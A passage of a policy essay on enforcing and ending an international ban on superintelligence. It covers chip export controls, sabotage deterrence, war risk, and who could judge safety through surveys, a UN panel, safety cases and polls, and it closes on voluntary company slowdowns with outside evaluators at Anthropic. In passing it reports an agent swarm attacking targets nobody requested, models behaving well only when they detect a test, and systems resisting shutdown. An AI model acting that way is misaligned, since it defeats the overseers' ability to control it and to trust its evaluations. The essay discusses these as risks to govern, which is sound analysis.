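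Governments could also raise L by handing over something valuable in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores an escrow, in which the United States would place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its commitments. Nobody would need the will to impose a penalty later, because the third party would already hold the assets. The paper describes the idea as speculative and says the United States is very unlikely to accept it today. Even a large deposit might not be enough. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves in 2022.

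### How long would a violator need?

Other governments also have to act within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get from an open or discovered breach to the forbidden system. In that time, they must notice the breach, agree on what happened, choose a response and make it work.

A country with 100,000 H100 chips in monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and start training. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about seven hours. Repeating one of the largest training runs of 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take nearly five months, or about two weeks with a million chips. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, so it is unclear which of these figures is closest to the real breakout time.

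Five months may be long enough for a threat or an embargo on spare parts to work, but ordinary economic sanctions usually take longer to have an effect. The available time would also shrink as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a five-month training run would take under seven weeks after one year and about 16 days after two.

Negotiators can try to lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build what the agreement forbids once it decided to break the rule. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by limiting the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium, so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. An AI agreement could similarly keep chips in small groups with slow connections between them, or require both sides to approve before a large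 cluster could run.

This works less well if AI systems can do the research on chips that a country already uses lawfully. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement, worries that very little separates permitted work, such as writing software autonomously, from a decisive military advantage. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety disagree. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they say that in most projections fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Nobody has seen such a process run to the end, so a government planning its response would be unwise to count on the longer estimates.

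### Protests, sanctions and supplies

The mildest response is to ask for an explanation, first in private and then in public. This takes little effort and gives a government that has done nothing wrong a chance to show it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, members can suspend the violator's access to shared hardware and impose trade or financial sanctions.

Scher and colleagues propose first offering countries outside the agreement rewards for joining, such as security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and turning to sanctions if those fail. They estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would stop working in a couple of years, when developers elsewhere caught up. But they expect the two countries together to have enough influence to get nearly every other country to join and to suppress dangerous AI work in those that refuse.

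That seems plausible for a country that has to import its chips. Sanctions on the United States or China would be much harder. Each can veto any UN Security Council measures against it. Each can hurt the other economically, as China showed in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, but few other countries could do much to either.

Cutting off a country's supply of chips and chip-making machines affects its AI development more directly than general sanctions do. Without new chips, the country can't expand its computing power quickly, and without the machines that make advanced chips, it may need many years to produce its own. The United States has restricted both since October 2022. A year later it extended its licensing rules for chip-making equipment to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries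 added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

Countries that export nuclear technology have tried something similar. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its first nuclear test in 1974, they formed a group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. That probably slowed India's programme, but India still tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A delay of that length would be very valuable in AI if the members used it to make the technology safe.

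### The American chip rule of November 2026

A recent example shows how much pressure chip supplies can create. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, so the chips never had to enter China. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this. The stated purpose, in a release by BIS (2026), is to stop companies using remote access to get round existing export controls. The rule is a national security measure and has nothing to do with an international slowdown. (The release calls the hardware "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips", another sign that a treaty could not leave the word undefined.)

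According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips must get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule still applies if an owner changes how it uses the chips after buying them.

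The threshold is low by industry standards but not by the draft treaty's. 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American companies there. Quartz (2026) had reported concerns that Chinese companies might have acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the necessary licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

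Early reports suggest that the new rule is putting pressure on Chinese developers. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source thought the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes Chinese developers under sudden pressure.

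These forecasts were made in the first days of the rule, though, and chips are not the only cause. Z.AI was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Z.AI has also tried to reduce the hardware it needs. In late November it released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, a chip shortage may encourage research into efficiency that makes compute limits harder to enforce.

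Washington could use these restrictions to bargain for a slowdown. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten China's supply of computing power to get a mutual one. This can work only if China believes that agreeing and keeping its word will ease the restrictions. If they will stay in place whatever it does, China has no reason to make concessions and is better off building its own chip industry, which would weaken the same threat next time.

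### Deterrence by sabotage

If a government has the chips it needs and ignores sanctions, the remaining option is to damage its project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, bases a theory of deterrence on this option, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In this theory, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying.

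MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war because the other would retaliate. But a state acting under MAIM would act pre-emptively, starting with espionage and covert sabotage. It could then move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy targets at present, because their data centres are too large and hot to put underground and security at most laboratories is lax. In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, so a country could use it against governments that never joined one.

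Abecassis doubts that the threat of sabotage would work. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the line that would trigger sabotage, but companies are automating their research gradually. A state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Its rivals would also struggle to see this from outside, which is Jason Ross Arnold's main concern in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this threat will persuade states to allow inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

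He also thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can restore a saved copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the simulation exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted AI development.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, identified another weakness, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so sabotage leaves it little worse off than giving up. In the formula above, L is then little more than the money and time wasted, so the chance of detection would have to be close to 100%. To raise L, the rival would have to threaten something other than the project, which brings the two countries much closer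 to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down its power grid. The comparison isn't very close, because a national blackout would be sudden and obvious to everyone, whereas AI's share of the research at Anthropic grew over months without anyone attacking a data centre.

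They also argue that the threat is useful even if a rival carries on, because the rival has to spend money on protection, makes slower progress, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable case for using MAIM to manage a race, but a ban needs more than delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also think deterrence could slow AI but not stop it permanently. They warn that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left. This is a problem for anyone who wants laboratories to protect their models from thieves, because much of the same security would keep out saboteurs.

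Abecassis would set the threshold for action earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Rivals can monitor those more easily and would have more time to respond. But a state would then have to threaten action against projects that were still far from dangerous.

### Would the prize be worth it?

All this assumes that superintelligence is worth having. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that had it alone could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear rival. A leader who believes this may set G, the gain from breaking the rule, so high that no realistic penalty would be a deterrent. Other states that share this belief may be afraid of falling behind and cheat because they expect others to.

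G may be lower. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear weapons. It also cites others who expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart.

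Rendall and colleagues' own reply is that a race to superintelligence is one that all of humanity could lose. A state gains nothing from a system that nobody controls. Let u be the chance that the system escapes control, and D the loss to the state that built it. Undetected cheating is then worth

(1 − u) × G − u × D.

If the risk of disaster, u, is 10%, cheating stops being attractive once the loss, D, is more than nine times the gain, G. A leader who put the risk at 0.01%, Ball's estimate for a deadly AI takeover, would be deterred only if they thought the loss was nearly 10,000 times the gain. The argument could persuade a government that fears disaster to hold back even without inspectors, but it would have almost no effect on one that thinks the risk is tiny.

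It also fails if a leader expects someone else to build the system anyway, because holding back would then only change who takes the risk of disaster. Wagman (2026) therefore argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. Shared fear might make the detection rates in the table more acceptable, but governments would still need evidence that their rivals were also afraid.

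### Could enforcement start a war?

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant this as a last resort under an international moratorium. Critics of a ban often cite the proposal, and such a strike could lead to nuclear war, because the countries most able to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan increases the danger of conflict because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody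 knows how states would react to an attack on their AI infrastructure, or whether a company's scientists would be lawful targets if its models supported a war.

International law gives little guidance on using force to stop AI training. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is not obviously an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, but other governments would have to accept this new interpretation before it could ease tensions.

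A government could also attack an innocent site by mistake. If 2% of suspected sites are breaking the rule, and a test flags 95% of those and 5% of the innocent ones, only about 28% of the flagged sites would be breaking the rule. A government that bombed every flagged site would therefore hit mostly innocent ones. A flag can justify a visit or a temporary shutdown, but an attack would need far stronger evidence.

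Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of war comes from the race, and that rivals would be tempted to attack each other's projects with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, and it supports an agreement more strongly than it supports sabotage. Inspectors, agreed limits and a long breakout time would give governments more chances to correct a false alarm before anyone attacked. But even under an agreement, if a nuclear-armed state clearly broke out, the others would have to either attack or let it finish, and their threat of force might not be believable.

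### Could it give governments too much power?

Enforcement at home carries a different risk. A government that can withhold a licence, jail executives and cut off a company's chips could use those powers against a company whose politics it disliked. It could also protect a favoured company by refusing licences to its competitors.

An agency can use such powers quickly. BIS released its chip rule on 15 November and it took effect four days later, although the public may comment until 19 January. The rule affects data centres around the world, though their host governments did not vote on it. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, thinks BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal.

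Courts and public hearings limit abuse, but they take time, and a regulator facing a short breakout time may not have much. As a compromise, the regulator could suspend a training run immediately but have to justify the decision to a judge within a few weeks. If the judge disagreed, the company could resume training and claim compensation from the government for the delay.

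## Who would decide that a ban may end?

A judge could review a regulator's order to stop one training run, but nobody has the job of reviewing a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. If a treaty adopted these conditions, governments could not lift the ban until both were met, and even then they would not have to lift it.

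The text leaves open who judges each condition, what evidence counts, how much agreement is enough and who can block the decision. Its signers also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In Hardin's launch release, Bengio says scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them, a standard that hardly any technology would meet. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low risk because not building it also has large downsides.

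The words "will be done" make the scientific condition stricter than it looks. Scientists could agree that safe superintelligence is possible and still doubt that a particular company, with particular safeguards, will achieve it.

### What would a survey of experts show?

A survey is the simplest way to look for a consensus. The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*, but had not published the 2024 results by October 2025. The figures usually cited therefore come from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The table compares them with results from two other surveys.

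| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers in the same survey | How likely are outcomes as bad as extinction? | 37.8% to 51.4% of them said at least 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same as in the first row | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% |
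| AI researchers, University College London survey | An open question, with no scenario supplied | 3% named existential risk |

The first and third rows come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the second from *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The last comes from a weaker source, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Intelligibberish argues that asking people for the probability of a disaster named in the question steers them towards extreme answers. That may be true, but an open question can understate concern, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still mention misinformation first.

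According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), individual estimates of the probability of "doom" run from almost zero to near certainty, partly because people define the word differently and make different assumptions about how institutions will respond. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reject the whole exercise, saying that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

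If a treaty had required 90% of researchers to put the risk below 1%, the condition would not have been met in 2023, when at least half put it at 5% or more. But those researchers were judging AI in general. To lift a ban, they would have to judge a specific project and its safeguards, and no large survey has covered that question.

The choice of experts could also determine the result. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The people who know such theories best tend to be the most worried, perhaps because they understand the danger or because worried people choose to study it. A survey limited to safety specialists would probably keep the ban in place for longer, while one that covered all AI researchers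 would include many employees of the companies asking to have it lifted.

### Could the UN's scientific panel judge?

Unlike survey respondents, members of a panel can discuss evidence before they reach a view. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the obvious candidate. The UN General Assembly set out its mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. UN officials can't change the panel's findings. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each report line by line.

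The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the July break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that stopping the incident gives no assurance that people can now reliably keep AI agents under control. That is close to a finding that the statement's first condition is unmet. But the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* states that the members estimated neither the probability nor the timing of one. The finding would justify keeping a ban already in force, but a government that wanted proof of danger before imposing one could still decide not to act.

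As it stands, the panel could not decide whether to lift a ban. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it reviews existing research instead of testing models. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it could not assess a military superintelligence project. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's future at the session that begins in September 2027.

The United States, which has most of the leading laboratories, also does not accept its authority. A United Nations record shows that the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, and that the United States and Paraguay voted against. According to the Philippine Inquirer, the American representative said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was "nontransparent".

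Critics with quite different politics also find the panel opaque. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the brief treats a company's careless testing as a mystery about the model. It prefers holding companies liable to basing the case for action on a contested theory of catastrophe. Companies could object to the panel's co-chairs, because Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence and Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Neither fact makes the panel wrong, but a body whose ruling could release or block trillions of dollars of investment would need to look impartial to both sides.

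### What would a safety case have to prove?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers examine the argument and evidence instead of counting opinions. Britain has required offshore oil operators to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments an AI developer could use to show that a system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. A superintelligent system is by definition not weak, and it would be better than any human at finding flaws in the safeguards, so the developer would have to rely heavily on the third argument. The evidence for that argument is poor, because a model may behave well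 only when it detects a test.

Long arguments are also fragile. If a case depends on 20 separate claims and reviewers are 99% sure of each, the chance that all 20 are true is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%,

assuming that the errors are independent. To be 99.9% sure of the whole case, they would need to be about 99.995% sure of each claim. No current test of an AI system's intentions comes near that.

Who writes the safety case also matters. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the document was full of errors and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company applying to build superintelligence would have a far stronger motive than those contractors to conclude that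 its system was safe.

A safety case can't establish a consensus by itself, since one regulator might accept it over the objections of most scientists. The developer could write the case, a rival team could look for flaws in it, and a scientific panel could then report which objections remained. The reviewers would need access to details that the company and its government want to keep secret, so outside scientists might have to trust a summary.

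### How would anyone measure public buy-in?

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the 2025 statement. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". The 73% and the 5% appear to be answers about regulation, so the 64% and the 5% may not be answers to the same question. The 64% endorsed the scientific condition, but that answer doesn't show whether they also wanted a separate veto for the public.

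AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an autumn 2026 poll in which 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

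The two 64% figures match by chance. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a ban, and "somewhat concerned" includes people who would accept the risk in exchange for cures. Together, the polls are good evidence that Americans have not given strong buy-in to superintelligence. They can't show what people would say about a specific project after scientists had declared it safe, because nobody has been able to ask that yet.

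A treaty that relied on polls would also have to limit how often anyone could take one. Suppose the ban ends once a poll shows 60% support for lifting it, and true support stays at 58%. A single random poll of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of reaching 60% by luck. With monthly polls, the chance that at least one reaches 60% within a year is about 72%. The treaty would need an agreed question, an independent pollster and probably a rule that several polls in a row must reach 60%.

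Members of a parliament can question witnesses and read secret evidence, and voters can remove them. But parliaments often have more say over joining a treaty than over leaving it. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty, yet President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. A ban could therefore end with less public support than it took to begin, unless the lifting clause required legislatures to approve. Even with that requirement, China's National People's Congress almost always approves what the leadership puts before it, so its vote would be weak evidence of Chinese public opinion.

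A referendum would show most clearly whether the public wants to end a ban, and it would allow months of public debate before the vote. However, the United States has no procedure for holding a national referendum. Governments can also hold another vote when they dislike the result. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after the EU had offered guarantees on matters such as tax and neutrality. If voters approved superintelligence after rejecting it in earlier votes, they might never get the chance to reverse that decision.

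### Which public counts?

All three polls covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people in Kenya as much as people in California, so it's hard to justify letting only the developers' home countries decide.

Any rule for ending a ban would give somebody an awkward amount of power. If every member country had to consent, even the smallest could keep the ban in place for everyone. If a majority of the world's people were enough, India and China, with over a third of them, would carry great weight, and Americans could be outvoted on what their own companies may build. The EU's usual voting rule is a compromise between the two, requiring 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A similar rule could work for a ban on superintelligence, though governments would cast the votes, and some governments don't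 represent their people.

### The conditions in the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets more detailed scientific conditions but none on public consent. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions once researchers have a "years-long track record" of solving problems in alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They would also want an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment and concentrated power.

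A track record is better evidence than a survey, because outsiders can check whether earlier solutions worked. But during the halt, researchers could build that record only on models no stronger than the agreement allowed. They would still have to argue that their methods would work on a system far more capable than any they had tested.

These are only suggestions in the paper's discussion. Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration, and because the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could at first keep the ban in force on its own. Other members could attend a review conference every three years but could not end the ban by vote.

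Scher and colleagues admit that the halt could also end if leaders feared a rival's secret project so much that they would rather abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

### Permanent ban or fixed date?

A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two conditions, and concluded that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The question proves little, because most technologies never had to meet such conditions, but the history of whaling gives the reader's suspicion more support.

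In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists later agreed on a cautious method for setting catch limits, but the commission was slow to adopt it, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993. Members then disagreed about inspections, and many opposed whaling regardless of the scientific advice. The suspension is still in force, and lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. Norway resumed whaling under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019. Opponents could similarly block the end of a ban on superintelligence even after scientists were satisfied, and a powerful country could lose patience and leave.

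A ban with a fixed end date would expire whether or not anyone had solved the problem it was meant to address. Companies could also stockpile chips during the ban and start racing to build frontier AI the day it ended.

Still, a ban could delay benefits that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year of delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A five-year ban would have to cut it by nearly four points. That is three quarters of the risk if we start from the researchers' median estimate of 5%, or about a quarter if we start from their mean of 16.2%. A longer wait would be justified if we assumed more realistic benefits or gave any weight to future generations.

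A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the member governments renew it, so its effect depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the United States and China vote every three years on whether to continue the ban, and each has an independent 90% chance of wanting it to continue. The chance of renewal at each vote is 81% if both countries must agree to renew, and 99% if either can renew the ban alone.

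| Rule | Chance of surviving one vote | Chance of surviving five votes |
|---|---|---|
| The ban ends unless both vote to renew it | 81% | 35% |
| The ban continues unless both vote to lift it | 99% | 95% |

The governments have the same opinions in both rows. If they disagree, the ban ends under the renewal rule, which exposes everyone to the danger, but continues under the lifting rule, which deprives people of whatever superintelligence would have given them. A mistaken renewal can be corrected three years later, while a mistaken release may never be, and this favours the lifting rule, at least in the early years. The default would matter less if a larger council decided by simple majority.

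Bans with sunset clauses have sometimes expired and sometimes been extended. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has repeatedly extended that ban, although a national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular risk to health or the environment.

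Governments could also lift a ban in stages. They might let one monitored project train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit, then study it for a year before deciding on the next step. In an exchange Mowshowitz quotes, Ball told Scott Alexander that he didn't understand how research could proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. Lifting the ban in stages would partly answer him, and would produce evidence that a complete halt can't. But if the parties lowered the limit again, researchers would still have the knowledge they had gained, and nobody knows in advance which step would be the dangerous one.

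## Can AI companies slow down without a treaty?

No government has banned superintelligence, but AI companies can slow down without a ban. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay saying they should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, but the company heads promised much less than they said they wanted.

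### What did the companies promise?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

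He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training. His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, so the plan doesn't hold it to any particular speed.

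Altman called evaluators inside companies a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He also wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work takes time and is worth it. Musk replied "Dario is right", which commits him to nothing. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

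On 29 September six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, and the White House is considering making these measures binding. The accord extended the promise of outside checks to more companies, but it hardly committed them to slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

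In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should require evaluators inside companies, risk assessments, testing and audits. It should also pace the frontier as a whole and set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

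### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has started to keep its one firm promise. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

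*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of the six independent researchers' access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

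METR began its first large assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and published it on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

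The access has already given the public a better picture of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, so it was still below the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have thought the threshold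 was further off.

The redactions are a serious weakness. METR writes that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, which is a broader right than the October terms describe. Anthropic justified removing most of the key evidence by saying that it might help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and readers can't tell which motive is the real one. METR's next reports will show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

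Some critics doubt that METR can be a check at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Funding seems less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August and doesn't depend on fees from Anthropic.

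Gyges is right that Anthropic could revoke the evaluators' access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Nolan (2026) calls the access "permanent" in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but no law makes it so. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, makes a related objection in Huamani and Chan's report. She says independent auditing will be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until companies settle their safety measures and make them public. METR's right to publish its findings partly answers this objection, but Anthropic still decides whether to act on them.

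Evaluators would also need something specific to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A promise to take adequate time is too vague to check, so a company would have to promise something more specific, such as "we will not start this training run before March".

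### What OpenAI stopped, and what it released

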